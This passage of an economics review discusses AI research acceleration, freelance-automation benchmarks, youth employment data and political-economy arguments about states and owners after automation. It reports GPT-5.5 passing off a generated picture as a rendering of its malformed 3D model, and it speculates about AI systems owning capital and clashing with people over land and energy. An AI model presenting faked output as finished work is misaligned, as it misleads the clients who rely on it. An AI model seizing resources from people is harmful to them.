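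Anthropic explained that it based its statement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore a forecast by people who have unusually good information but also a financial stake in the company. Outside evaluators thought the company could have issued a warning sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

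### Whether AI has good judgment about experiments

Even if compute limits research, AI can speed it up by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, which was the same in every attempt, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one advanced graphics processor. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and *TasteVal* used the best human attempt as the standard.

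Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the experts with less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient (range 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282, compared with about $9,100 for the experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since.

The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' best scores, doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, without accelerating. AI was therefore getting much quicker at reaching the level of a good human researcher but not correspondingly quicker at going beyond it, and a runaway would eventually require AI to go far beyond it.

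Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and checked about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. They found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent anything under these conditions either. In 92% of their submissions they tuned or combined known methods, and in the rest they modified one. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the 40-hour limit as much as the limits of AI.

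The problems were also tidier than real research, because each came with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, two models became about half as efficient, although four problems were too few to rule out chance. Models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, which one leading model rarely did.

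The test also didn't ask AI to choose which problems to work on, and other studies suggest that this remains a weakness. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models research papers up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

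These tests partly reward agreement with human taste, so they would penalise a machine with better ideas than people. Still, choosing problems could be the step that continues to require people, and their involvement would make runaway progress much less likely. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the model by Cunningham and colleagues and found that if AI ran the whole laboratory, acceleration would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, acceleration would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

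In another forecasting model, by the AI Futures Project, the same results moved the median forecast for the arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. The extrapolations assume that the three-month doubling continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments.

### From faster AI to faster economic growth

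Runaway progress in AI research would not necessarily cause runaway economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most businesses would pay for. AI could improve explosively at the narrow abilities but only gradually at the broad ones.

Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a further obstacle. When tasks are complements, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Suppose AI becomes a thousand times as productive in some share of the economy's work while productivity in the rest stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

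| Share of work that AI improves | Total rise in output | Average yearly growth over 20 years | Average yearly growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4% | 7% |
| 80% | 5 times | 8% | 17% |
| 95% | 20 times | 16% | 35% |

Only the last case exceeds Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, and only if the change takes about ten years. Growth then stops unless AI begins to automate the remaining 5% of the work. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong while machines cannot do some essential tasks, but it no longer holds if they can eventually do all of them, as in Restrepo's model.

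Science could be an exception, because a discovery can raise productivity everywhere. Restrepo finds that automating science would raise economic growth but not make it explode unless compute itself exploded. Suppose each doubling of technology takes three doublings of research effort, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the number of human researchers grows by 3% a year, technology improves by about 1% a year. If machines do the research and compute grows by 30% a year, technology improves by about 9% a year. That would transform living standards within a generation, but the rate would stay at about 9% as long as compute kept growing at 30%.

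For the rate to keep rising, compute would have to grow faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop that could make this happen: AI raises output, the extra income pays for more computers, and those computers run more AI. Unlike software improvements, which can run on computers a company already owns, this loop requires new ones. The need to build and finance chip factories and power stations could slow it.

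## What the figures on work and growth show so far

If machines were starting to make people superfluous, or progress had begun to accelerate uncontrollably, this should eventually affect figures on paid work, employment and output. The main positions imply different figures.

| Position | What to expect by late 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity has begun | Output or productivity growing faster each year | Growth close to its old rate |
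| Human labour will lose its value | AI completing whole paid projects, fewer jobs where it can, a falling labour share | AI still managing only fragments of jobs |
| People will go on being paid | Displaced workers finding other work at similar pay | Lasting unemployment or falling pay among them |
| AI is a normal technology | Abilities improving well ahead of employment and productivity | Sudden change across many industries at once |

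Rising wages would not be evidence against the second position, because wages rise before they collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. The table has no row for the forecast that owners would get rid of surplus people, because that forecast is about a world in which owners no longer need workers, and owners still need them now.

### What AI can do for pay

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to measure how often AI can complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work, each with the brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, including floor plans, product designs, animated advertisements, video games and data analysis. The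 median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the majority judges the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In the original tests, the judges agreed 94% of the time.

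| Published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best agent went from 6 acceptable projects to about 99 in thirteen months. The figure of 99 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports about 21% for the next-best models.

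Some of the rise comes from better equipment. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July tests, in which each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, which the 2025 tests lacked, criticised the work and sent it back for revision. This hardly matters to an employer, who can buy the same equipment, but it means the models themselves improved by less than the rise shown in the table.

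Early failures were often crude. In 2025, 18% of the submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026, failures were harder to spot. Asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 built a malformed model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering the model. A judge had to open the model to notice the problem. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.3% that people accepted.

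The July results also limit what anyone can infer from METR's time horizons. METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. That holds for software, but on the index a model's success rate didn't fall as projects got longer. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some artwork that takes a person hours. A forecast that AI will complete year-long software tasks by 2028 is therefore weak evidence about other remote work.

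### Why passing a project is not replacing a worker

The index leaves out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work done in teams, such as project management. The freelancers also supplied the briefs for work they had already finished, so the briefs contained everything needed. Real clients often leave things out or change their minds, and part of a freelancer's job is to find out what they want.

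A 41% pass rate also saves less than 41% of the cost. Suppose a client tries AI on every $200 project and hires a person whenever the AI fails. The client saves $200 on 41.3% of projects, an average of about $83 per project. If the attempt and the time spent checking it cost more than that, hiring a person from the start would have been cheaper. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. A client who spent the full $150 would lose money on the median project but save money on one costing $600. Cheaper models, or a reliable way to predict which projects AI will get right, would change this quickly.

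Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment, using its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the newer models Epoch tested in November, including Fable 5.2, met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, but the result is similar to that of Snorkel AI's broader test, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, on which the best agent passed 45.9% of 122 professional tasks.

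These scores show that AI can complete some paid tasks in full, not just help with parts of them. They are still far too low for an employer to do without people, because an employer would not keep a worker for long if their work was acceptable less than half the time.

### Robots and driverless cars

Physical work is changing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 new industrial robots installed in 2024, and annual installations had barely changed since 2021. About 4.7 million robots were in operation, or roughly one for every 770 workers in the world. Most repeat a fixed movement in a factory and are far less versatile than the general-purpose machines in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

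Driverless cars are the best example of machines doing a whole physical job among the public. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, work that people used to do. Uber alone reported 3.5 billion trips and deliveries in the third quarter of 2025, or about 270 million a week, so Waymo's total is about 0.2% of Uber's.

The large gap between office work and physical work matters for wages. As long as machines can't do most physical jobs cheaply, people who lose office work can move into those jobs. But the extra applicants could push down pay for physical work.

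### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed study of jobs so far found no widespread losses but a growing gap among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for American employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

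Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. About half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs rather than losses in the exposed ones.

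Employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and courses, which is most of what new graduates offer, but complements knowledge gained through practice. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly used it to improve their own work.

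Employers mostly made the change by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Young workers already in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave than before, but those looking for such jobs were less likely to get one. This spares current workers and makes the loss harder to see, because redundancy counts don't include people who were never hired.

Trends in base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs. If the price of machine work were already capping wages, pay in exposed jobs should have fallen. But employers are often reluctant to cut pay, and the records don't include bonuses or shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

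### Interest rates, over-hiring and other suspects

Young people's employment began to fall at a time when several things besides AI could have reduced hiring. The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Firms hire less when borrowing is more expensive, and newcomers are affected first. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. A change in tax law made it more expensive to employ software developers. Some economists also think remote work makes firms less willing to take on beginners, who are harder to train at a distance.

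Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
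| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Some of the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't explain it either, because the gap is almost as large without those companies and computing jobs.

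Education is much harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared, and graduates tend to work in exposed occupations. But if AI is best at what people learn in formal education, then allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, and had lost that lead by late 2022. A return to normal would explain that loss, but not the further 17 points by which they then fell behind.

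A more serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's clients, which are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among the youngest workers was 13 points in the payroll records but 2 in a large national survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error included zero. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a short summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to the Census Bureau's revisions to its figures. Government administrative records show a pattern closer to that in the payroll records. The researchers call their results descriptive and say the data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

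Two earlier studies found smaller effects. In one of them, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Unlike the payroll study, this one could compare AI users with non-users. However, its data end in 2024, when chatbots could answer questions but rarely finish a project.

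Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab (2025) measured how quickly the mix of American jobs was changing by the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. If an economy with 60 clerks and 40 nurses became one with 55 clerks and 45 nurses, the figure would be 5%. In the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, the mix changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the early internet, and some of that change began before ChatGPT. The measure would detect a general upheaval, but 22-year-olds are such a small part of the workforce that a fall in their hiring would hardly affect it, so the Yale and ADP results are compatible.

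### Freelancers and AI companies

Changes should appear earlier among freelancers, because clients hire them for one project at a time and can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers and nearly 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories of work most exposed to AI. Education, past jobs and client ratings became about 8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

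That is roughly what the price-ceiling argument implies. If AI lets a mediocre writer produce competent copy, clients have less reason to pay extra for a good writer. But a 7% fall in demand is small for a market where projects are short and AI can do many of them.

Freelancers may also be moving to other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a joint study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if people believe that AI creates work, and larger projects for some freelancers don't help those who have lost clients. Still, the finding is consistent with demand moving to new combinations of skills instead of disappearing.

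An AI company is another place to look for early signs, since it adopts its own products first. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Each employee produced more code, closed more sales or processed more contracts. The company filled a smaller share of its technical vacancies with junior staff, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and less on technical knowledge.

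People's attention had become the limiting factor at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead. This supports Narayanan's prediction that people will spend less time building things and more time checking them. Anthropic also has a strong reason to remove this limit, and the means to try.

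### Labour's shrinking share

American workers' share of income was falling long before language models. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But in the series the paper uses for its own estimates, the share fell by only about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019. The bureau's figure for businesses outside farming was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That series covers a narrower part of the economy, which may account for some of the drop from 58.4% to 53.8%.

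Economists blame the decline on automation, foreign competition, weaker unions, an ageing population and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI can't have started the decline, which was well under way in 2000, though it may be adding to it now.

Autor and Kausik argue that a falling labour share may be good for wages. A worker's hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If output is $100 an hour and the share is 60%, the wage is $60. If automation cuts the share to 55% but raises output to $120, the wage rises to $66. In their model, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Automation raises wages by making work more productive while the share is above that level, but lowers them once the share is below it, and the wage reaches zero if the share does.

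The study estimates that the labour share is above the best level in all 12 rich countries it covers. For the United States, it calculates that reducing the labour share by 1% (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%, and that the fall in the share produced about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The argument in principle is sound, but the estimate is fragile because it depends on the units for capital. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, the change in wages depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work. If a country has $200 of capital per hour and a labour share of 60%, a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.2%. If the same capital is entered as 0.2 thousand dollars, wages fall by about 2% instead. This happens because the model assumes output would not depend on the labour share if there were exactly one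 unit of capital per hour, and nothing in the economy determines whether that unit should be a dollar or a thousand dollars.

Autor and Kausik also acknowledge that their result is about average wages in competitive markets. If labor's share of income is falling because large companies have gained the power to charge more or pay less, wages fall. The record low of 2025 is therefore consistent with workers becoming less necessary, becoming better off, or neither.

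### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like on its way to unbounded growth. In his model, growth accelerates only if cheap computing can easily replace other inputs. Each step towards such growth shows up in ordinary statistics. The table gives his main tests, which he ran before modern language models existed, alongside American figures from 2024 onwards.

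| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Between 2% and 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but within the range of past booms |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Still rising |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No | Data centres are multiplying, but are a small part of all capital |
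| Computers and software become a larger part of capital | Yes, slowly | A surge of investment |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No | Real hourly pay rose by about 1% in 2025 |
| People spend a growing share of their money on information products as these get cheaper | No | Unclear |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even if the rising trends continued, they would take many decades to reach the point where growth takes off.

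The figures have changed most for investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Part of that money went on imported chips, which add nothing to domestic output, so his figure overstates the contribution. Building data centres also raises output through the construction itself, as building hotels does. For a singularity, the computers would have to raise output after construction ends, which is what the productivity figures measure.

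Those figures have improved, but a few good years aren't an acceleration in Nordhaus's sense. American productivity also grew by close to 3% a year around 2000, when firms were first using the internet, and then slowed. Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year is about seven times the world economy's current growth rate.

### Growth that has slowed

Robert Gordon, an economic historian at Northwestern University, goes further and argues that the age of rapid growth is over. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he measured how fast output grew beyond what extra labour and capital could explain. The rate was about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, but about 0.65% between 1970 and 2014. Electricity, the car, running water and antibiotics transformed almost every part of life, and those changes could happen only once. Computers transformed a narrower range of activities and produced just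 one decade of faster growth, from the mid-1990s.

Gordon's figures are a strong objection to Kurzweil's version of the singularity. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially throughout the slowdown, so cheaper computing evidently doesn't make the whole economy grow faster. The figures are a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because people still had to do nearly all the thinking before 2014, while computers did calculations for them. The period therefore can't show what happens when machines do the thinking as well. Output figures also miss some benefits, such as free maps and encyclopedias, though economists who have tried to value these mostly find them too small to explain the slowdown.

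Stripe's 2026 figures are the best evidence that growth could soon change. Kahn reports that sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the largest increase in the company's history, and that the number of firms using its incorporation service more than doubled. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more revenue than the median business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage.

These are large changes, but they describe one company's customers. Census data show one-person firms up by 20%, far less than the rise in Stripe's incorporations, so Stripe may be gaining customers from its rivals or attracting the kind of founder who uses AI most. Revenue also isn't the same as output, because a firm that charges $100 for a service and pays $80 of it to an AI company has added only $20. The boom in one-person firms may be happening because AI lets people do the work of a whole staff, or because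 nobody will hire them. Comparing what the owners earn with what they would have earned in a job would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Which predictions survive

Payroll records show that AI had not put large numbers of Americans out of work by mid-2026. The growth figures show no economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense so far, but they don't rule out Clark's weaker claim that science has sped up beyond people's ability to follow it. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI can complete at least some real commissions from start to finish, contrary to the sceptical view that it cannot.

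The evidence is less decisive about the view that AI is a normal technology. AI's abilities have improved much faster than employment or productivity has changed, as that view predicts. But the best score on the index was below 5% in early 2026, so for most of the period covered by the employment studies, AI could not do the work it was supposed to be taking. These data therefore cannot show whether AI's abilities take a long time to have an effect or had only just arrived.

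Kapanadze (2026) points out in *Robotize this* that the shipping container cut the cost of loading a tonne of cargo from $5.86 to $0.16 and eliminated nearly all dockworkers' jobs, while the growth in trade created work elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect displaced workers to find new jobs as long as there are jobs that machines can't do. No existing data can show what happens when machines can do every job, or whether customers would pay extra for a person when an equally good machine is available.

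The next few years could provide better tests. If AI is beginning to replace experience as well as book learning, employment among workers in their thirties and forties should start to fall behind in jobs exposed to AI, as it has among the young. If machine prices are capping wages, base pay in those jobs should fall too. And if displaced workers are crowding into physical work, pay there should weaken even while robots are still rare.

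## Whether owners and states would support people they do not need

Whether owners and states would support people who can't live on their wages depends on how much it would cost and whether they have any reason to pay.

### What support would cost

Giving each of the world's 8.2 billion people $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would cost about $9 trillion a year. That is about 5% of world output, which is roughly $170 trillion a year. Both totals are in 2021 dollars adjusted for local prices, so $3 buys about the same amount everywhere.

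Nobody in a rich country could live on $3 a day, so the table also includes the World Bank's line for upper-middle-income countries and the US government's 2021 poverty line for a person living alone.

| Income per person | Yearly cost for everyone | Share of current world output | Share of ten times that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | $9 trillion | 5% | 0.5% |
| $8.30 a day | $25 trillion | 15% | 1.5% |
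| $35 a day | $105 trillion | 62% | 6% |

Rising land and energy prices would stop the share from falling that far. Suppose $1 of the $3 pays for land and energy, whose prices rise in step with output, while other prices stay the same. In an economy ten times as large, the same standard of living would cost $12 a day, or about 2% of output. The share would never fall below about 1.8%, however large the economy grew.

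Owners and states could still afford to support people they did not need, unless the price of land or energy rose faster than output. Whether they did so would depend on who was willing to pay and who had the power to make others pay.

### Why states came to look after people

States do far more for ordinary people than they did a few centuries ago. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give three reasons. Enlightenment ideas gave individuals more moral weight, growth made it affordable to help the poor, and states with free, educated and prosperous citizens became stronger than their rivals. AI that replaces workers would make help even more affordable, and its effect on moral ideas is uncertain, but states would no longer gain an advantage over their rivals by looking after people.

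*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces that advantage to the state's need for workers and soldiers, as Harari does, and also for taxpayers. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. Even autocracies have had to invest in their people, and in South Korea and Taiwan that investment helped bring about democracy two generations later.

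If AI did all the work, governments would no longer recover the money they spend on schools through the taxes of former pupils. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that leaves many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. A state that lives mainly on such income, known as a rentier state, has little financial reason to make its citizens productive. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it won't run out and could replace the officials and soldiers that every oil state still needs.

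### What happened in oil states

Oil states have treated their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had one autocrat for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

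Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear being overthrown. Neither ruler needed a productive population, but Oman's had more reason to keep his people content. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks such differences and wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

The Gulf states also show that governments do not always look after the people who do the work. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, yet the secure public jobs, land and allowances go to citizens, whose claim on the state comes from citizenship rather than usefulness.

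Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data from 113 countries, that oil wealth was associated with authoritarian government. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that foreign oil companies had been collecting. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from rulers receiving the money directly, so it matters whether AI income goes to governments, companies or the public.

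Existing institutions seem to matter too. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. It saved much of the revenue in a public fund that now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

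Alaska's voters created a similar fund in 1976, and since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between about $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because of a budget shortfall. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend must compete for money in each year's budget like any other programme. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee a dividend.

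These examples show that a democracy can share income that hardly anyone worked for. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) draws the same lesson from petroleum and treats the public funds of Singapore and Abu Dhabi as models for AI. But every oil state has still needed human workers, officials and soldiers, so none is a full test of the intelligence curse.

### Gradual disempowerment

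Kulveit and colleagues argue that democratic protection would also weaken. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they cannot run without human participation. As AI replaces people as workers, advisers, officials and police, both kinds of influence weaken. This could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI rebelling, because a firm that insists on slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits its use of AI falls behind its rivals.

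When people lose power in one area, this causes them to lose it in others. Companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more. If the government taxes AI companies to support everyone else, citizens who used to fund the state could come to depend on it, giving the state more power over them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people live well but direct less and less of the economy, from an absolute loss, in which they can't afford food, land or energy. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

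*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments could direct support to those who lose their jobs. That is true at the start, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether votes would still influence the state once it no longer needed the voters. *Against the permanent underclass* points out that industrial workers in the West escaped lasting poverty through unions, strikes and political power. Full automation would remove much of that power, since a strike works only if the employer loses output.

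The end of conscription gives some reason for hope. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973, so both governments lost one of their reasons to keep ordinary people content. Neither took away anyone's vote, and both later spent more on welfare. So rights can outlast one of the needs that helped create them, although both states still needed workers and taxpayers.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A slump, mass protests or a serious AI accident could interrupt that progress and prompt voters to intervene while they still had the power.

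### The dispute over the permanent underclass

Some people in the technology industry hope to escape what they call the permanent underclass by getting rich before their labour loses its value. In June 2026, Fernando Borretti argued in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that this plan would fail even for billionaires.

Borretti assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. In this scenario, companies replace their workers, and the state taxes the machines' output to pay for welfare. A few shareholders still own the companies, but neither the machines nor the state needs them, because AI runs the companies and the state can give it orders directly. The shareholders own "nothing except pieces of paper", which have value only while the state honors them.

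Borretti expects that in a war for survival, the state would take the owners' factories and arrest anyone who resisted. Governments that seize businesses today usually regret it, because people stop investing and working hard when they expect to lose the proceeds, but an obedient AI would keep working for its new owner.

Politicians and generals would be replaced next. They need sleep and know only a fraction of what AI knows, so a state that left its decisions to AI would beat one that waited for people to decide. This could therefore happen even if nobody wanted it.

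Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, replied that Borretti had left out law, democracy and rights. Some precedents support him. President Truman seized America's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled against him and he gave them back. In the Second World War, when Britain's survival was at stake, its government requisitioned property and taxed the highest incomes at more than 90%, but it paid compensation and didn't arrest people for being rich. However, human judges and officials enforced those limits. Borretti expects AI to replace them too, in which case law would protect owners only if the machines that enforced it also obeyed it.

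Borretti's reasoning also suggests a more hopeful outcome. If AI works equally well whoever owns it, a democratic government could transfer the shares to the public and lose little output. Everyone else would then benefit from the weakness of the rich, as long as voters still controlled the state.

Borretti concedes that an economy in which people and AI both had productive roles might outperform one run by AI alone, because of comparative advantage. Alex Imas, Jan Kulveit and the AI researcher Richard Ngo disputed what Ricardo's theory implies in this case. The theory assumes that each side keeps its property and can refuse to trade, so it doesn't explain why a much stronger party would pay for land it could take.

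### How owners could lose out peacefully

Owners might also lose their position without a war or a seizure. Europe's landed aristocrats held most of the capital and much of the political power when the Industrial Revolution began. Industrialists overtook them within two centuries, because most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, not farmland.

AI systems could overtake human owners in a similar way if they could keep what they earned. Kulveit and colleagues raised the possibility in 2025 that some AI systems would in effect own themselves. Suppose that people own all capital at the start and the economy keeps doubling. With each doubling, a tenth of the gain on people's capital goes to AI systems, which keep all the gains on their own capital. People would own 60% of all capital after ten doublings and only 8% after fifty. But they would be about 600 times as rich after the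 first ten doublings as they were at the start.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a dual economy in which the human share shrinks towards zero while total growth speeds up. People could live comfortably in it as long as the AI systems respected their property. But humans and AI systems might eventually come into conflict over land, energy and minerals, and owning company shares would then be of little help to people. The law does not currently treat software as an owner, so to control property an AI would need new legal rights, people to act as owners on its behalf, or a way to ignore the law.

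### People who already live without working

Rich countries already support many people who produce nothing for the market. On average their governments spend about a fifth of national income on social programmes, and pensions are the largest item. They also pay for the lifelong care of people whose disabilities have always prevented them from working. A state that cared only about its return on investment would cut these payments first.

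Pensioners have advantages that a jobless population might lack. They vote in large numbers, they paid contributions while they worked, and younger workers expect to grow old themselves. People with severe disabilities usually have relatives who work and pay taxes, but hardly anyone would after full automation. But since nearly everyone would need support, the great majority of voters would defend it.

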